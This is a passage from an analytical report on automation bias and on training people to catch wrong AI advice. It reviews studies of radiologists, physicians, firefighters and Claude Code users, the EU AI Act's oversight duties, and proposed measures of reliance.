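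Some consumer drones also have a beginner mode that limits their range and speed. This makes early mistakes less serious, but it does not expose pilots to deliberately selected automation errors or give them feedback on those errors, so it lacks most of what makes early tasks instructive. None of the drone studies described here tested whether certification or a beginner mode leads pilots to intervene at better moments.

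The people who act on a drone's information may not be the ones who fly it. In *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones* (2025), Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues report that Thai firefighters often preferred updates from a dedicated drone pilot to messages from an autonomous drone. One coordinator explained that automatic alerts could be ambiguous, so the team asked the pilot to confirm them before acting. In a team like this, training the pilot to judge the alerts may be more useful than giving every firefighter a confidence display. The researchers recommend clearer handovers and displays of the system's confidence, but did not test these or any training.

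### Wrong advice to trained doctors

Professional experience only partly protects against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

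| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

At these rates, the three groups would get about 62%, 64% and 71% of the last 40 mammograms right. Someone who accepted every suggestion would get 70%. The less experienced radiologists would have done better by doing the same, because they also rejected about a fifth of the system's correct suggestions. Making them generally more suspicious would not have fixed that. All the radiologists had an error-free start, so the experiment cannot show how much the first ten cases contributed.

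Unlike these radiologists, the 44 physicians in a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had received special training in using AI. All worked in Pakistan and had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished.

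The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations shown to half of the physicians. The other half saw all six unaltered. Three physicians who did not know which group a participant was in scored the quality of the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 73.3% in the group with errors and 84.9% in the group without. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time with errors and 90.5% without.

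Trained physicians still did worse when some of the advice was wrong. Because both groups had taken the course, the trial does not show whether the course made that drop any smaller.

It is also unclear how much of the drop came from over-reliance. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if accuracy on the other three was unaffected, the gap in first-choice accuracy on the altered cases was about 29 points, twice the overall gap. The researchers attribute the harm to automation bias, but part of the gap could come from physicians not getting good advice. Suppose the group with sound advice got 90% of the altered cases right and the other group got 61%. If physicians would get 61% right on their own, the wrong advice had no net effect on accuracy, and the right advice raised it by 29 points. If they would get 80% right on their own, the wrong advice lowered accuracy by 19 points and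 the right advice raised it by 10. Telling these possibilities apart requires a group that receives no AI advice.

To test the course itself, researchers would also need physicians who had not taken it. They could randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then randomly give each physician sound or partly wrong advice.

One earlier experiment with professionals did vary the training. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of those working without AI solved it, against about 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to use it. GPT-4 is long out of date, and these figures do not carry over to current models. But the overview taught people how to get good output from the model, which is a different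 skill from noticing when the output is wrong. There was no sign that it protected them from the model's mistakes.

### Coding agents and experience

Many people now learn to supervise AI on the job, without a trainer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) presents usage data from Claude Code, an AI agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. By default, users must approve each action. They can instead approve all actions automatically and interrupt the agent if they see a problem.

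Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions. (A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking every step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

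That would be a sensible thing to learn, but the same figures could arise without any learning. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If all 20 of the first group but only 30 of the second reach 750 sessions, the share of users who approve automatically rises from 20% to 40% although no one has changed their behaviour. Researchers can rule out this selection effect by following the same people over time.

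The agent may also have changed, since a user's 750th session may use a newer model that needs less checking than the one in the tenth. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models, better users or a better product could have caused both changes. To separate the effect of experience from that of the model, a researcher could compare new and experienced users who had the same model in the same week.

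Anthropic offers one piece of evidence that better models are not the whole explanation. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45, rather than jumping with each new model. But users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would smooth out the jumps. The length of the longest turns also doesn't measure how often people approve or interrupt.

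The rise in interruptions is even harder to interpret. Someone who approves each step can stop a bad action by refusing it, while someone who approves automatically has to interrupt, so part of the increase may be the same objections made later. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. In its sample, people gave missing context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. In another 17% they stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone. Claude itself assigned these reasons from the records. The data do not show how often people interrupted work that was going well or how many errors they let through, so we cannot calculate a hit rate or correct rejection rate.

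Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines the outcomes of about 400,000 sessions. A model used each transcript to rate the user's knowledge of the task and whether the session succeeded. Novices had a success confirmed by evidence such as passing tests in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of the others. These figures compare sessions from the same month with the same kind of work and similar estimated value, so newer models or easier kinds of task don't easily explain the gap.

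Expertise here means knowledge of the problem, not practice with the agent. An accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert when asking for a script to reconcile accounts. The finding doesn't explain why approvals rise with use, but it suggests that a user needs to know the subject well enough to notice a wrong result. The ratings may exaggerate the benefit of expertise, because they were based partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. A session that goes badly can make anyone look like a novice. The sample also covers about 235,000 people with fewer than two sessions each on average, so it mostly compares different people and cannot show how one person improves.

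### Legal duties to train

In the European Union, Article 4 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to give their staff sufficient "AI literacy". The European Commission's proposal for the later amendments would have replaced this with a duty on governments to encourage such measures. Neither wording requires evidence that the measures work. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets human overseers understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output, and Article 26 requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The amendments entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review,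 2026). None of these articles sets a minimum correct rejection rate or any other test of reliance, so an organisation could probably point to a course like the one the physicians took without measuring whether its staff had become better at rejecting wrong advice.

### Readiness from interaction records

In *From Accuracy to Readiness*, Lee (2026) proposes a framework for measuring whether people are ready to work with an AI, based on records of what they do with it. For each case, the software would record the person's first answer, the AI's answer, the person's final answer and, once known, the correct one. The paper contains no new data. For an earlier paper, *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI* (2024), Lee and two colleagues interviewed 12 health professionals and four students.

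Several measures follow from these records. One is regret, the share of cases in which the final answer is wrong although either the person's first answer or the AI's was right. Another is the reliance slope, which is the share of right advice that people accept minus the share of wrong advice that they accept:

reliance slope = *H* − *F*,

with *H* and *F* as in the earlier formulas for d′ and c. A slope of 1 means that the person accepts all the right advice and none of the wrong, and 0 means that acceptance has nothing to do with whether the advice is right.

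The slope is easier to explain than d′, but it mixes discrimination with bias. In the earlier table of invented results, the course that only raised acceptance lowers the slope from 0.38 to 0.34, as if the operator had become slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong, although d′ stays the same. The course that improved discrimination raises the slope to 0.68, so the larger change shows up in both measures.

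Someone who never looks at the advice can still have a good slope, just as they can have a good hit rate. Lee's framework can detect this because it also counts changes between the first and final answers. Lee defines one of these changes, "AI-harm", as a correct first answer followed by a wrong final one, but the formula does not include what the AI advised. It would count a case as AI-harm even if the advice was right and the person switched to a wrong answer anyway.

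Lee also suggests tracking these measures over a moving window of recent cases and ending a person's training once the measures are stable, which would adapt the length of onboarding to the person. But a good AI rarely gives wrong advice. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a window of 50 cases contains about five errors, and accepting one more of them lowers the slope by 0.20. Estimating a 16% acceptance rate for wrong advice with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 54 errors, which means about 540 cases with this AI, or 5,400 with one that is right 99% of the time.

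Someone also has to find out the correct answers. Lee suggests checking a sample of cases or, when the answers aren't known until later, using signs such as disagreements and referrals to a supervisor. Those signs are easier to collect, but a pathologist can disagree with a correct diagnosis as well as a wrong one. An employer could instead mix in old cases with known answers and planted errors, which would supply enough wrong advice to measure without waiting for the AI to make real mistakes. The employer would have to keep those cases out of live decisions. As with the tutorials, too many planted errors could also make staff underestimate the AI.
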